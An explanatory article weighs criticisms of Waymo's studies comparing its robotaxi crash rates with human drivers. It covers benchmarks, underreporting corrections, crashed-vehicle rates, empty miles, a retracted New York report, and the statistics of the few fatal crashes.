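# Criticisms of Waymo's safety comparisons with human drivers, and the replies

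## What the Waymo studies measure and who disputes them

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Since 2023 it has published studies that compare how often its cars crash with how often human drivers crash on similar streets. In each study, Waymo's cars had a much lower rate of crashes that injure people. On its Safety Impact Data Hub, a web page with the running totals, Waymo calls its system "safer than the overall human driver population" in the areas where it operates. Some engineers, traffic-safety researchers and journalists think the evidence does not yet support that claim, or supports only part of it.

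Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research and best practices, co-authored the three main papers and has answered some of the critics by name. According to Swiss Re's online profile, *Trent Victor*, he was senior technical leader at the Volvo Cars Safety Centre and an adjunct professor of driver behaviour at Chalmers, a Swedish university, before joining Waymo. He coordinates Waymo's work with outside groups that write industry standards.

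In the earliest of the three papers, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023; journal version 2024), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated how often human drivers crash in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The paper includes no Waymo crashes, but it showed that comparisons go wrong if they ignore region, road type or vehicle type. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues then compared Waymo's first 7.14 million rider-only miles with those rates. Rider-only miles are driven with no human in the driver's seat, with or without a passenger. Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to police. The third paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted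 the crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

The early figures were uncertain. Waymo (2023) first announced the 7.1-million-mile result as reductions of 85% and 57%, but the numbers in the final paper are slightly lower. The paper's 80% reduction in injury crashes was based on four such crashes, three in Phoenix and one in San Francisco, and its 95% confidence interval was 44% to 96%. Waymo has since driven almost forty times as far, so objections to the size of that first sample are mostly out of date.

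### Where the numbers come from

This kind of comparison needs only four numbers, each from a different source: crashes and miles driven, for both Waymo and human drivers.

Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo selects the crashes in which its car had no human in the driver's seat, was not parked, and hit or was hit by something. The last two conditions match the police data used for human drivers, which do not count parked or untouched cars as crashed vehicles. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault, so the data include a crash in which another driver runs into a Waymo waiting at a red light.

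The mileage figures come from Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and that Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS is an insurer-funded research body that has made its own comparison. Waymo publishes the miles for each city and for map cells of about half a square mile, so outsiders can rerun the calculation, but only with Waymo's mileage figures.

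For human drivers, the number of crashed vehicles comes from state police records, and the miles driven come from government traffic estimates. Waymo's researchers limit both figures to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Dividing crashed vehicles by miles gives the human benchmark, the crash rate with which Waymo compares its own. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, a later paper by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, including Victor, added benchmarks for freeways.

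Two adjustments raise the human crash rate used as the benchmark, which widens Waymo's lead. The first corrects for underreporting of injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% of them are never reported to the police. The second gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Much of the dispute is about whether the resulting benchmark is the right comparison.

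### The three outcomes and the current figures

One of the three main outcomes Waymo's hub reports is the any-injury-reported crash, in which somebody reports or alleges that a person was hurt, however slightly, inside the Waymo or outside it. Waymo applies this definition broadly. In one case, a minibike rider fell off, and the riderless bike tumbled into the Waymo's lane and hit the car. The collision had not caused the rider's minor injuries, but Waymo (2025) says in the hub's release notes that it counts the crash because police databases would count it for a human driver.

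The airbag outcome covers any crash in which an airbag opens in any vehicle involved. It depends less on judgement than an injury claim does.

A crash counts as "serious injury or worse" if police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. Waymo checks this by requesting the police report for every crash that it first reported to the federal agency as serious or fatal. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown. Under the method Waymo describes, it would not check a crash that it first reported as causing a moderate injury, even if police recorded a more severe one.

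Through June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The hub gives these results for the five areas together:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
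| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The last column is calculated from the crash rates and the miles driven. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles (3.77 × 271.3). Waymo's rate of 0.67 gives about 182, which is 841 (82%) fewer.

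In the post that announced these figures, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and equated the 841 fewer injury crashes with "at least 841 people" who avoided injury. That inference is reasonable, because every injury crash hurts at least one person. However, the 841 is the difference between the 182 crashes that happened and an estimate of 1,023 for human drivers, so it depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark were a third too high, human drivers would have had about 767 injury crashes, and the number avoided would fall to about 585. The percentage reduction would change much less, from 82% to 76%. A critic would therefore have to find a very large error in the benchmark to overturn the injury result rather than reduce its size.

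The 95% figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. The hub's percentages imply about three Waymo crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. That gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but with so few Waymo crashes, a few cases marked unknown could shift the percentage noticeably.

The human benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's own injury rate does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's claimed reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, and most of that difference comes from San Francisco's higher human benchmark.

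Waymo attaches 95% confidence intervals to its rates and percentages. These account for random variation in the crash counts, but not for errors in the human benchmark. Nearly all of that variation comes from Waymo's counts, since the human data cover billions of miles. Waymo acknowledges on the hub that it has no straightforward way to compute an interval for the underreporting estimate, and that a national estimate may not fit the cities where it drives.

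### Why the studies count crashed vehicles

All of these figures are crashed-vehicle rates, meaning the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a given kind divided by the miles driven by all vehicles in the group. Using the wrong kind of rate can double the apparent crash rate of a driverless fleet.

On its hub, Waymo illustrates the difference between a crash rate and a crashed-vehicle rate with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have driven 200 miles and had one crash, so the crash rate is one per 200 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the crashed-vehicle rate is one per 100 miles, which matches each driver's experience of one crash in 100 miles.

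Suppose a driverless car also drives 100 miles and then collides with somebody outside its fleet. Its company records one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car looks twice as dangerous as the other two if that rate is compared with one crash per 200 miles, even though each of the three cars drove 100 miles and crashed once. The rates are equal if the comparison uses one crashed vehicle per 100 miles instead.

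Waymo is right on this point, and the error is easy to make because official summaries usually count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles over roughly 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

A drawback of the method is that a crash that hurts five people counts the same as a crash that hurts one. Waymo could not easily count injured people instead, because the Standing General Order records only the worst injury in each crash.

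### The 2025 change to the reporting rule

Until 16 June 2025, the Standing General Order required companies to report any property damage, even a scratch. Under an amendment that took effect that day, they must report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, a single vehicle was involved, or their own car struck another vehicle or an object. A company therefore doesn't have to report a light bump from behind by another driver, but must still report an equally light one that its driverless car causes.

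Waymo expects the change to have no effect on its three main outcomes. That seems right, because the order still covers every crash with an alleged injury or an opened airbag, whatever the damage. But in September 2025 Waymo announced that it would stop publishing its comparison of all crashes, however minor, because no set of human data follows the changed order's lopsided rule.

Waymo had also done worst in this comparison. In the 7.1-million-mile study, Kusano and colleagues counted 8.8 Waymo crashes of any severity per million miles against a human benchmark of 9.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In San Francisco Waymo's rate was higher than the benchmark, 16.5 against 10.5, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. In about half of the Waymo crashes, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour, and few human drivers would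 report such minor contact. Waymo had long called this benchmark its least trustworthy, with some justification. Still, the hub now shows only outcomes on which Waymo's lead is large. In June 2025 Waymo had also removed police-reported crashes from the main page, because California's police records miss many crashes that cause only damage, but kept them in the download files.

### The critics

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg article published that January, brings together many of the objections. David Zipper, a journalist and senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, interviewed independent researchers and concluded that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Waymo had driven about 127 million miles at the time, less than half of its present total.

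Henry Liu, an engineering professor who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, told Zipper that he lacks the information to judge, mainly because Waymo controls what it releases. He also objects that Waymo's operating domain (the places, road types and conditions in which the system is allowed to drive) is mostly slow city streets, which he thinks poorly represent human driving in general. Still, he is "quite confident" that the technology will eventually prove safer.

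Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Waymo needs far more miles before anyone can compare death rates, and that companies should restart the count after each major software update. Matthew Raifman, a senior researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the deaths in crashes involving its cars and found fewer miles per death than for the average American driver. But he agrees with Koopman that Waymo has driven too few miles for a clear conclusion.

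Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, wants Waymo to disclose how much its cars depend on remote assistance, which is help from staff outside the car. In a 2024 paper, she put Waymo's crash rate at four times the human rate. Kusano and colleagues reject that result because they say it relies on mismatched data.

Zipper quotes Victor as saying that Waymo had achieved "more than a ten-fold reduction in serious injury or worse crashes" in its cities. Victor also said that every major software update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review, but this does not settle whether crash records from old and new versions should be combined. He conceded that Waymo does not yet have the mileage to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Zipper attributes the replies about data access and remote assistance to the company, without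 naming a spokesperson.

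## Which crashes are counted and which human drivers are the yardstick

Many of the technical objections to Waymo's crash-rate studies are about whether the studies count the same crashes for Waymo as for human drivers, and whether the average driver in Phoenix or San Francisco is the right benchmark.

### The underreporting correction

According to the federal estimate, police never learn of 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's researchers therefore divide the police-recorded human rate by 0.68, the share of crashes that are reported. This underreporting correction raises the human benchmark for injury crashes by 47%.

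The US road safety agency estimated that national figure from police records, insurance data and a telephone survey. Waymo applies the figure to every city but concedes that reporting habits may differ between them. The benchmark for Los Angeles is too high if people there report a larger share of their injury crashes than Americans in general do, and too low if they report a smaller share, in which case Waymo's safety advantage is larger than the published one.

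This criticism would have its largest effect if every injury crash in these cities had been reported to the police, so that the benchmark needed no correction for underreporting. The benchmark would then fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% below it instead of 82%. In Los Angeles, where Waymo's lead is smallest, the reduction would shrink from 65% to about 49%.

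The other two main outcomes, airbag deployments and serious injuries, are not corrected for underreporting, and Waymo's lead on them is at least as large. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also made no such correction and still found 81% fewer injury crashes. The objection therefore supports little more than a small reduction in the headline figure.

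### Crashes the studies leave out

Suppose a van swerves around a braking Waymo and hits a cyclist. Waymo may have to report the crash to the federal agency because its car allegedly contributed, but the comparison excludes the crash if nothing touched the Waymo. The comparison also excludes crashes in which somebody runs into a Waymo waiting in a valid parking space, which the hub defines as a marked space or a spot within 18 inches of the kerb.

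Both exclusions lower Waymo's count, but they also match the police data for human drivers. Counting such crashes only for Waymo would make its cars look worse than human drivers who had the same crashes.

That seems a complete answer for parked cars. The no-contact rule is harder to defend, because treating the records equally does not guarantee that Waymos and human drivers cause such crashes equally often. Driverless cars sometimes stop where a person would not. Zipper describes many Waymos freezing during a San Francisco power outage in December 2025 and jamming major intersections. A crash counts if another car hits a stalled Waymo, as Waymo points out on the hub, but not if two other cars collide while trying to get past it. There is also no human figure to compare such collisions with. Outsiders could look for these cases, because Waymo publishes the federal report numbers of the crashes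 it includes.

### Empty cars

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, told Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for around half of their mileage in California, so he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis. He assumes that a robotaxi is empty half the time and has one passenger the other half, an average of 0.5 occupants. An ordinary taxi also has a driver, which raises the average to 1.5.

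Koopman's figure of half for empty miles is slightly high. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, so about 42% of their miles are empty. Ethan Teicher, a Waymo spokesman, says this share is falling. Using 42% for both kinds of taxi in Koopman's calculation gives 37% instead of a third, so his point still holds.

The institute's crash data support him too. Teoh and colleagues looked at 64 driverless Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The Waymo was empty in 31 of them, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes in which someone was inside. They call this a statistical bias and one reason for Waymo's low injury rate, but add that exposing fewer people to injury can reasonably count as a benefit.

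These figures allow a rough estimate of the bias. Of the 64 crashes, 21 involved a known or possible injury. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, about 29 would have. Raising the hub's current injury rate proportionally, from 0.67 to 0.93 per million miles, still leaves it 75% below the human benchmark. Removing the underreporting correction as well leaves it 64% below. The estimate comes from a small set of older crashes, but the bias would have to be several times larger to explain the whole gap.

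Kelsey Piper, a journalist whose wife works at Google, gives a simpler reply in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Airbags can open in an empty Waymo, so empty cars should not distort the comparison of airbag crashes, which shows about the same reduction as the comparison of injury crashes. Piper adds that most serious injuries on city streets happen to pedestrians and motorcyclists, who can be hurt whether or not the car has a passenger.

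The hub's breakdown by crash type supports this. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where the benchmark predicts 93, and 9 that injured a cyclist, where it predicts 65. The institute did not find a lower rate of cyclist crashes, but it had data on only three.

Empty miles are a separate problem because they add traffic without transporting anyone. At California's ratio, Waymo drives 1.71 miles for each mile it carries a passenger. Counting the crashes from all of those miles but dividing by only the miles with a passenger raises Waymo's rate to about 1.15 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That is still 70% below the benchmark for human drivers, who are nearly always travelling somewhere themselves. This calculation leaves out any trips that people make only because robotaxis are available.

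### Slower streets and untested places

Henry Liu objects that Waymo's record includes slow city streets, with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. "It's not apples to apples," he told Zipper.

He would plainly be right if Waymo compared itself with a national average, but its benchmark is local and leaves out freeways, as do its own figures. Waymo then adjusts for location. Its researchers divide each area into small map cells, work out the human crash rate in each cell, and average those rates, weighting each by how much Waymo drives there rather than how much people do.

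In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown, weighting the human rates to match raises the benchmark to 5. A Waymo rate of 1 would be 67% lower than the unadjusted benchmark and 80% lower than the adjusted one. The adjustment makes Waymo look better, but it is also fairer, because a person who drove mainly downtown would crash more often too.

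Piper makes a similar reply to Liu, arguing that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, so comparing Waymo with human drivers there makes Waymo look better. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the location adjustment weights places, not speed limits, and a single cell can contain both a quiet side street and a fast main road. In the institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes. Even with freeways removed, about 20% of the human drivers' crashes were on roads with limits above 45, and none of Waymo's were.

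Those are shares of crashes, not of miles, and almost a quarter of the human crashes had no recorded speed limit. The institute also compared whole urban areas, so Waymo's location adjustment should remove some of the difference. Still, the benchmark probably includes some driving that is faster than Waymo's. Speed makes crashes worse, so this matters most for the 95% reduction in serious injuries.

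Waymo's comparisons still don't adjust for time of day. Human drivers generally crash more often late at night, but Waymo's researchers can't separate night from day because the mileage data they use are annual averages. The lack of adjustment may well work against Waymo. In the institute's sample, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which would make sense if Waymo does more of its driving at night.

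Snow is untested because none of the five areas gets much of it. The published comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to compare when it last updated the hub.

Waymo's safety record in one city is some evidence of how it will perform in another. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how insurers might price liability cover for driverless cars, modelled 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas. A model that shared information between cities clearly outperformed one that treated each city alone. An article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) therefore went too far in arguing that the industry's record in Atlanta and Phoenix "tells us very little" about Atlantic Avenue or the Queensboro Bridge in New York.

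Jang also tried weighting cities by how closely their streets resemble each other, and estimated that Waymo would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could detect an advantage from the weighting. For now, nobody can say with much confidence which of Waymo's cities is the best guide to New York. Waymo's Teicher has also cautioned against extrapolating the company's safety record from one place to another.

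### Average drivers or good ones

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, texting or half asleep, as well as many old cars. Some safety advocates think beating that average is a poor test. Fitzgerald (2026) writes in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* that being safer than humans is "better than nothing" but still "an unlivable standard".

Waymo replies that its studies measure the effect of its cars on the "status quo", meaning the driving that people actually do. Researchers judged automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control the same way. Waymo also says it lacks the data for a stricter test. Calculating a crash rate for sober drivers requires knowing their mileage, and nobody records how many miles people drive sober or drunk in each city. Vehicle age is easier to account for, and an insurance study that compared Waymo with newer cars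 found nearly the same reductions.

The institute's researchers consider it legitimate to ask both how people drive on average and how well a person could drive. The average is the more useful comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, provided that they replace average driving. It is much less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to let a robotaxi drive instead.

Even so, attentive and sober drivers would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes to match Waymo's present injury rate. That would be hard, because good driving offers limited protection against some crashes, such as being hit from behind. Of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and in the institute's smaller sample the Waymo was usually the car in front.

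Waymo has tried to compare its system directly with a good driver in simulation. Its attentive-driver model represents a person looking at the road ahead and neither sleepy nor intoxicated. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) says such a driver "simply does not exist" in the human population, since nobody is attentive all the time.

The model does not use a fixed reaction time. Its clock starts when events depart from what the driver expected, and the response is quick if the surprise is sudden, as when the car ahead brakes hard, and slower if the danger builds up gradually. A second model then works out the braking or swerving. Waymo's researchers put both the attentive driver and their own software into reconstructions of fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, in the role of the driver who has to respond to somebody else's mistake. The results cover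 the cases that still required an evasive manoeuvre:

| | Collisions avoided | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive-driver model | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's 2022 software | 75% | 93% |

Waymo did better, but by a much smaller margin than it does against the average driver. In these simulations, a sober driver who was watching the road would have had most of the same benefit. The test used old software, and Waymo built both the driver model and the simulation. The results can't be converted into a crash rate, because no real group of drivers matches the model.

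The model also has a limit when Waymo applies it to a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo defended the car's response using an attentive-driver model, which can show how an alert person would have braked once the child appeared, but not whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly near a school. In Waymo's own 2022 work, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down early, so a fair comparison would assume that the human driver can also anticipate hazards.

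### Taxi and ride-hail drivers

Some critics want Waymo compared with professional drivers, because its taxis will partly replace them. In July 2026 two New York organisations published a report that made this comparison: the advocacy group Open Plans and Hunter College's Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program, which is led by a former city traffic commissioner. They claimed in Open Plans' press release, *NEW STUDY*, that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was one and a half times that of New York's for-hire fleet.

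Waymo's cars had been in three such crashes in 220 million driverless miles nationwide, or 0.014 per million miles. New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts had been in 16 over 1.75 billion miles in 2025, or 0.009 per million. But when injury crashes of every severity were counted, Waymo's rate was 67% lower.

Three crashes is a very small sample. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) examines one of them, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a queue of cars at a red light in San Francisco, killing a person in one car and pushing that car into an empty Waymo that was also waiting. Without that crash, Waymo's rate would have been the same as the for-hire fleet's. Excluding it only for Waymo would be unfair, because Waymo's own studies count crashes regardless of fault, but a difference that depends on one crash is weak evidence. The report's own confidence intervals also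 overlapped.

City Journal, crediting Jonathan Nolan, identified a worse problem in the report, which had used two definitions of serious injury. Its figures for all New York traffic included fractures and concussions, and showed about 13 fatal or serious crashes for every fatal one. Its for-hire figures came from the city's taxi regulator, which counted only injuries that were life-threatening or likely to cause lasting disability. Those figures showed 16 fatal or serious crashes, 15 of them fatal. Applying the citywide ratio to the for-hire fleet gives about 190 fatal or serious crashes instead of 16, and makes Waymo's rate about one-eighth of the fleet's.

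The report's safety analysis was then retracted. An editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) attributes the retraction to discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions. *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that the revised version found Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the for-hire fleet and 87% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 87% figure is almost exactly what City Journal's rough correction implies.

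Trent Victor said Waymo was glad to see the report corrected and called the preceding weeks "counterproductive" to public discussion. Schwartz conceded that "maybe it's not as bad as we made it sound", but insisted that problems remain. He now expects robotaxis to eventually become clearly safer than professional drivers.

The revised figures favour Waymo, but they still compare Waymo's cars in other cities with taxis in New York, so Teicher's warning about extrapolating from one place to another applies to them too. On its current web page, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* calls Waymo's early record "encouraging" and maintains that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday ones. The report's original injury figures don't support the claim about for-hire drivers. According to City Journal, Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than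 other New York drivers, and yellow-cab drivers had more still, though stricter reporting rules for professionals may explain part of the difference.

Waymo says on its hub that no public data exist for comparing it with taxis or ride-hail drivers "across a wide range of outcomes". More limited data do exist. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, excluding freeways. Driverless Waymos had fewer crashes per mile than the Uber drivers, while cars from Cruise, a rival company that has since closed, had more.

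Chen and Shladover thought their samples were too small to show whether either system was safer than people. Their Uber figures also came from 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and their Waymo figures from 2022 and 2023. They had little choice of year, because Lyft's 2020 filing with the state regulator was only 30% complete, and in 2021 both Lyft and Uber blacked out much of their trip data as confidential.

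## What the small number of fatal crashes can show

Small samples are an even bigger problem for deaths than for injuries. American drivers travel about 80 million miles for each road death, so even a fleet as large as Waymo's should be in only a few fatal crashes. Critics and defenders have still drawn opposite conclusions from the first two fatal crashes.

### The fatal crashes so far

Both crashes happened within Waymo's first 127 million rider-only miles, which it completed in September 2025. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars waiting at a red light. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that a passenger in one of the other cars and a dog died. Federal records showed no earlier fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

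The second crash was in Tempe, near Phoenix, on 14 September 2025. A Waymo spokesperson said the car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later, another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025), which cites a local broadcaster. The Waymo was empty, as was the one in the San Francisco crash.

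Waymo's hub doesn't report deaths separately, so a later count has to come from other sources. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or opened an airbag between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. The only death it mentions is the motorcyclist's.

A third fatal crash happened in Dallas on 7 August 2026 (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). An SUV travelling at about 35 miles per hour hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the Waymo had already slowed from 24 to about 5 miles per hour and that the man struck its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

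That makes three known fatal crashes by early December 2026. Two of them fall within the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of June. The company was then driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would bring the total to roughly 360 million by now. The count may still change, because a crash on 16 November involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

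### Three calculations from two deaths

Matthew Raifman, the Berkeley researcher, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two deaths. The result, 63.5 million miles per death, is worse than the figure of about 80 million for American drivers. Raifman told Zipper that miles per death is "the most accurate measure of safety that we have".

Zipper's Bloomberg article first said that Americans drive 123 million miles per death, which made Waymo's death rate look almost twice as high as theirs. Bloomberg corrected the figure on 20 January 2026, two weeks after publication. The national rate is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 79 million, which makes Waymo's apparent death rate about 26% higher than the human rate.

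In The Argument, Kelsey Piper had pointed out this error and a second one, which the correction did not fix. The human figure is all deaths divided by the miles of all vehicles, including every vehicle in each fatal crash. Raifman's Waymo figure counts the whole death against Waymo but includes only Waymo's miles. For the San Francisco crash, which involved seven vehicles, it leaves out the miles of the other six. This mismatch of units, which Waymo avoids by using crashed-vehicle rates, makes any small fleet look worse than the traffic around it.

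Piper instead counts involvement in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers. Piper calculates that human-driven vehicles travel about 56 million miles for each involvement in a fatal crash. Waymo's figure is slightly better, at 63.5 million miles.

Phil Koopman, one of Waymo's most persistent critics, prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is one third of the Tempe death, which involved three vehicles, and one seventh of the San Francisco death, which involved seven, for a total of about 0.47 deaths. Koopman argues that only this method gives a figure that can be compared with total deaths divided by total miles. It also gives Waymo its best result.

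The table shows the results of applying the three methods to the two deaths, first at 127 million miles and then at the June 2026 mileage. All figures are in millions of miles, and higher figures indicate safer driving.

| Method | Waymo at 127 million miles | Waymo at 271.3 million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raifman: miles per death, mixed units | 63.5 | 136 | 80 |
| Piper: miles per fatal crash involvement | 63.5 | 136 | 56 |
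| Koopman: miles per death, shared among vehicles | about 270 | about 570 | 80 |

Piper's method is the easiest to defend, because it treats both sides alike and matches the rest of Waymo's figures. Koopman's is also consistent, but Waymo objects on its hub that sharing out casualties gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. This effect is large when there are only two deaths. If a Waymo had also killed a pedestrian with no other vehicle involved, Waymo's share at 127 million miles would have tripled to about 1.5 deaths, bringing its rate close to the human one.

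By June, even Raifman's method, which is biased against Waymo, made the company's cars look safer than human drivers. The ranking reversed within nine months simply because no further deaths occurred, which is a good reason not to have relied much on the earlier ranking.

### How many miles would be enough

Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are too few to estimate the fatal crash rate precisely. If fatal crashes happen at random at a steady underlying rate, the 95% Poisson confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 7.22 expected crashes. Two or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance at the lower limit, as would two or fewer at the upper limit. Dividing the limits by 127 million miles gives a range of 0.19 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

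Piper's figure for human drivers, converted to the same units, is 1.8. Two crashes would therefore not have been surprising whether Waymo's cars were nine times safer than human drivers or three times more dangerous.

With the June mileage, the interval narrows to between 0.09 and 2.7, which still contains the human rate. Human drivers would have been in about five fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same risk would have been in two or fewer about one time in seven. Adding the Dallas crash and the estimated mileage since June gives an interval of 0.17 to 2.4. The evidence favours Waymo but is not statistically significant.

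Trent Victor concedes there is "not yet sufficient mileage" for a conclusion about deaths, but told Zipper that one will become possible as the miles accumulate. On its hub, Waymo gives the same reason for not showing deaths separately, and says it has already published the human benchmark it will use.

Estimates of the mileage needed vary widely. A 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put it at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than the human average of one per 100 million miles. He expected this to take around 20 years at Waymo's rate at the time of 50,000 paid rides a week. Waymo has since grown too much for that timescale to apply, but it has not met the condition of no fatal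 crashes. More recently, Koopman has suggested that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles.

The range is wide because a small improvement takes many more miles to detect than a large one. If we use Piper's 56 million miles as the human figure, a fleet with 20% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need more than 5 billion miles to prove it. Koopman's 2 billion miles would be enough to confirm a reduction of about a third.

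A larger reduction would show up much sooner. If Waymo had no more fatal crashes after the one in Dallas, its rate would become significantly lower than the human rate at about 490 million miles, which it could reach in the summer of 2027. If fatal crashes continued at the pace of three per 360 million miles, Waymo would need roughly 800 million miles. Koopman's figure therefore looks cautious. It is not unreasonable, though, because the national average includes rural roads and freeways and is a crude benchmark for city taxis. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 2 billion miles in late 2034, or in 2029 if its weekly mileage doubled every year.

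### Do fewer serious crashes mean fewer deaths?

Piper argues that nobody needs to wait that long. When an outcome is too rare to study, researchers usually study a more common one closely linked to it. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers that involve serious injuries, airbag deployments or pedestrians, so it would be odd if they did not also have fewer fatal ones.

Waymo adds that its system is designed to reduce the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drunk driving and distraction. In the Chandler simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Waymo ran these simulations itself, but the pattern fits the known deaths, since a human driver's vehicle struck the victim or the victim's car in all three.

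The inference would fail if Waymo's serious crashes were much deadlier than those of human drivers. Henry Liu suggests they might be, because passengers may not wear seat belts if they assume a robotaxi will keep them safe. Studies have found that ride-hail passengers buckle up less often than people in private cars. Waymo says it requires seat belts, but some passengers may not comply.

A better answer is that few riders are in violent crashes. The hub's figures imply about 13 crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags opened, against about 288 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Unbelted riders would have to be many times more likely to die in such crashes to cancel out that difference. The Waymo was empty in all three known fatal crashes, so seat belt use inside it did not affect the deaths.

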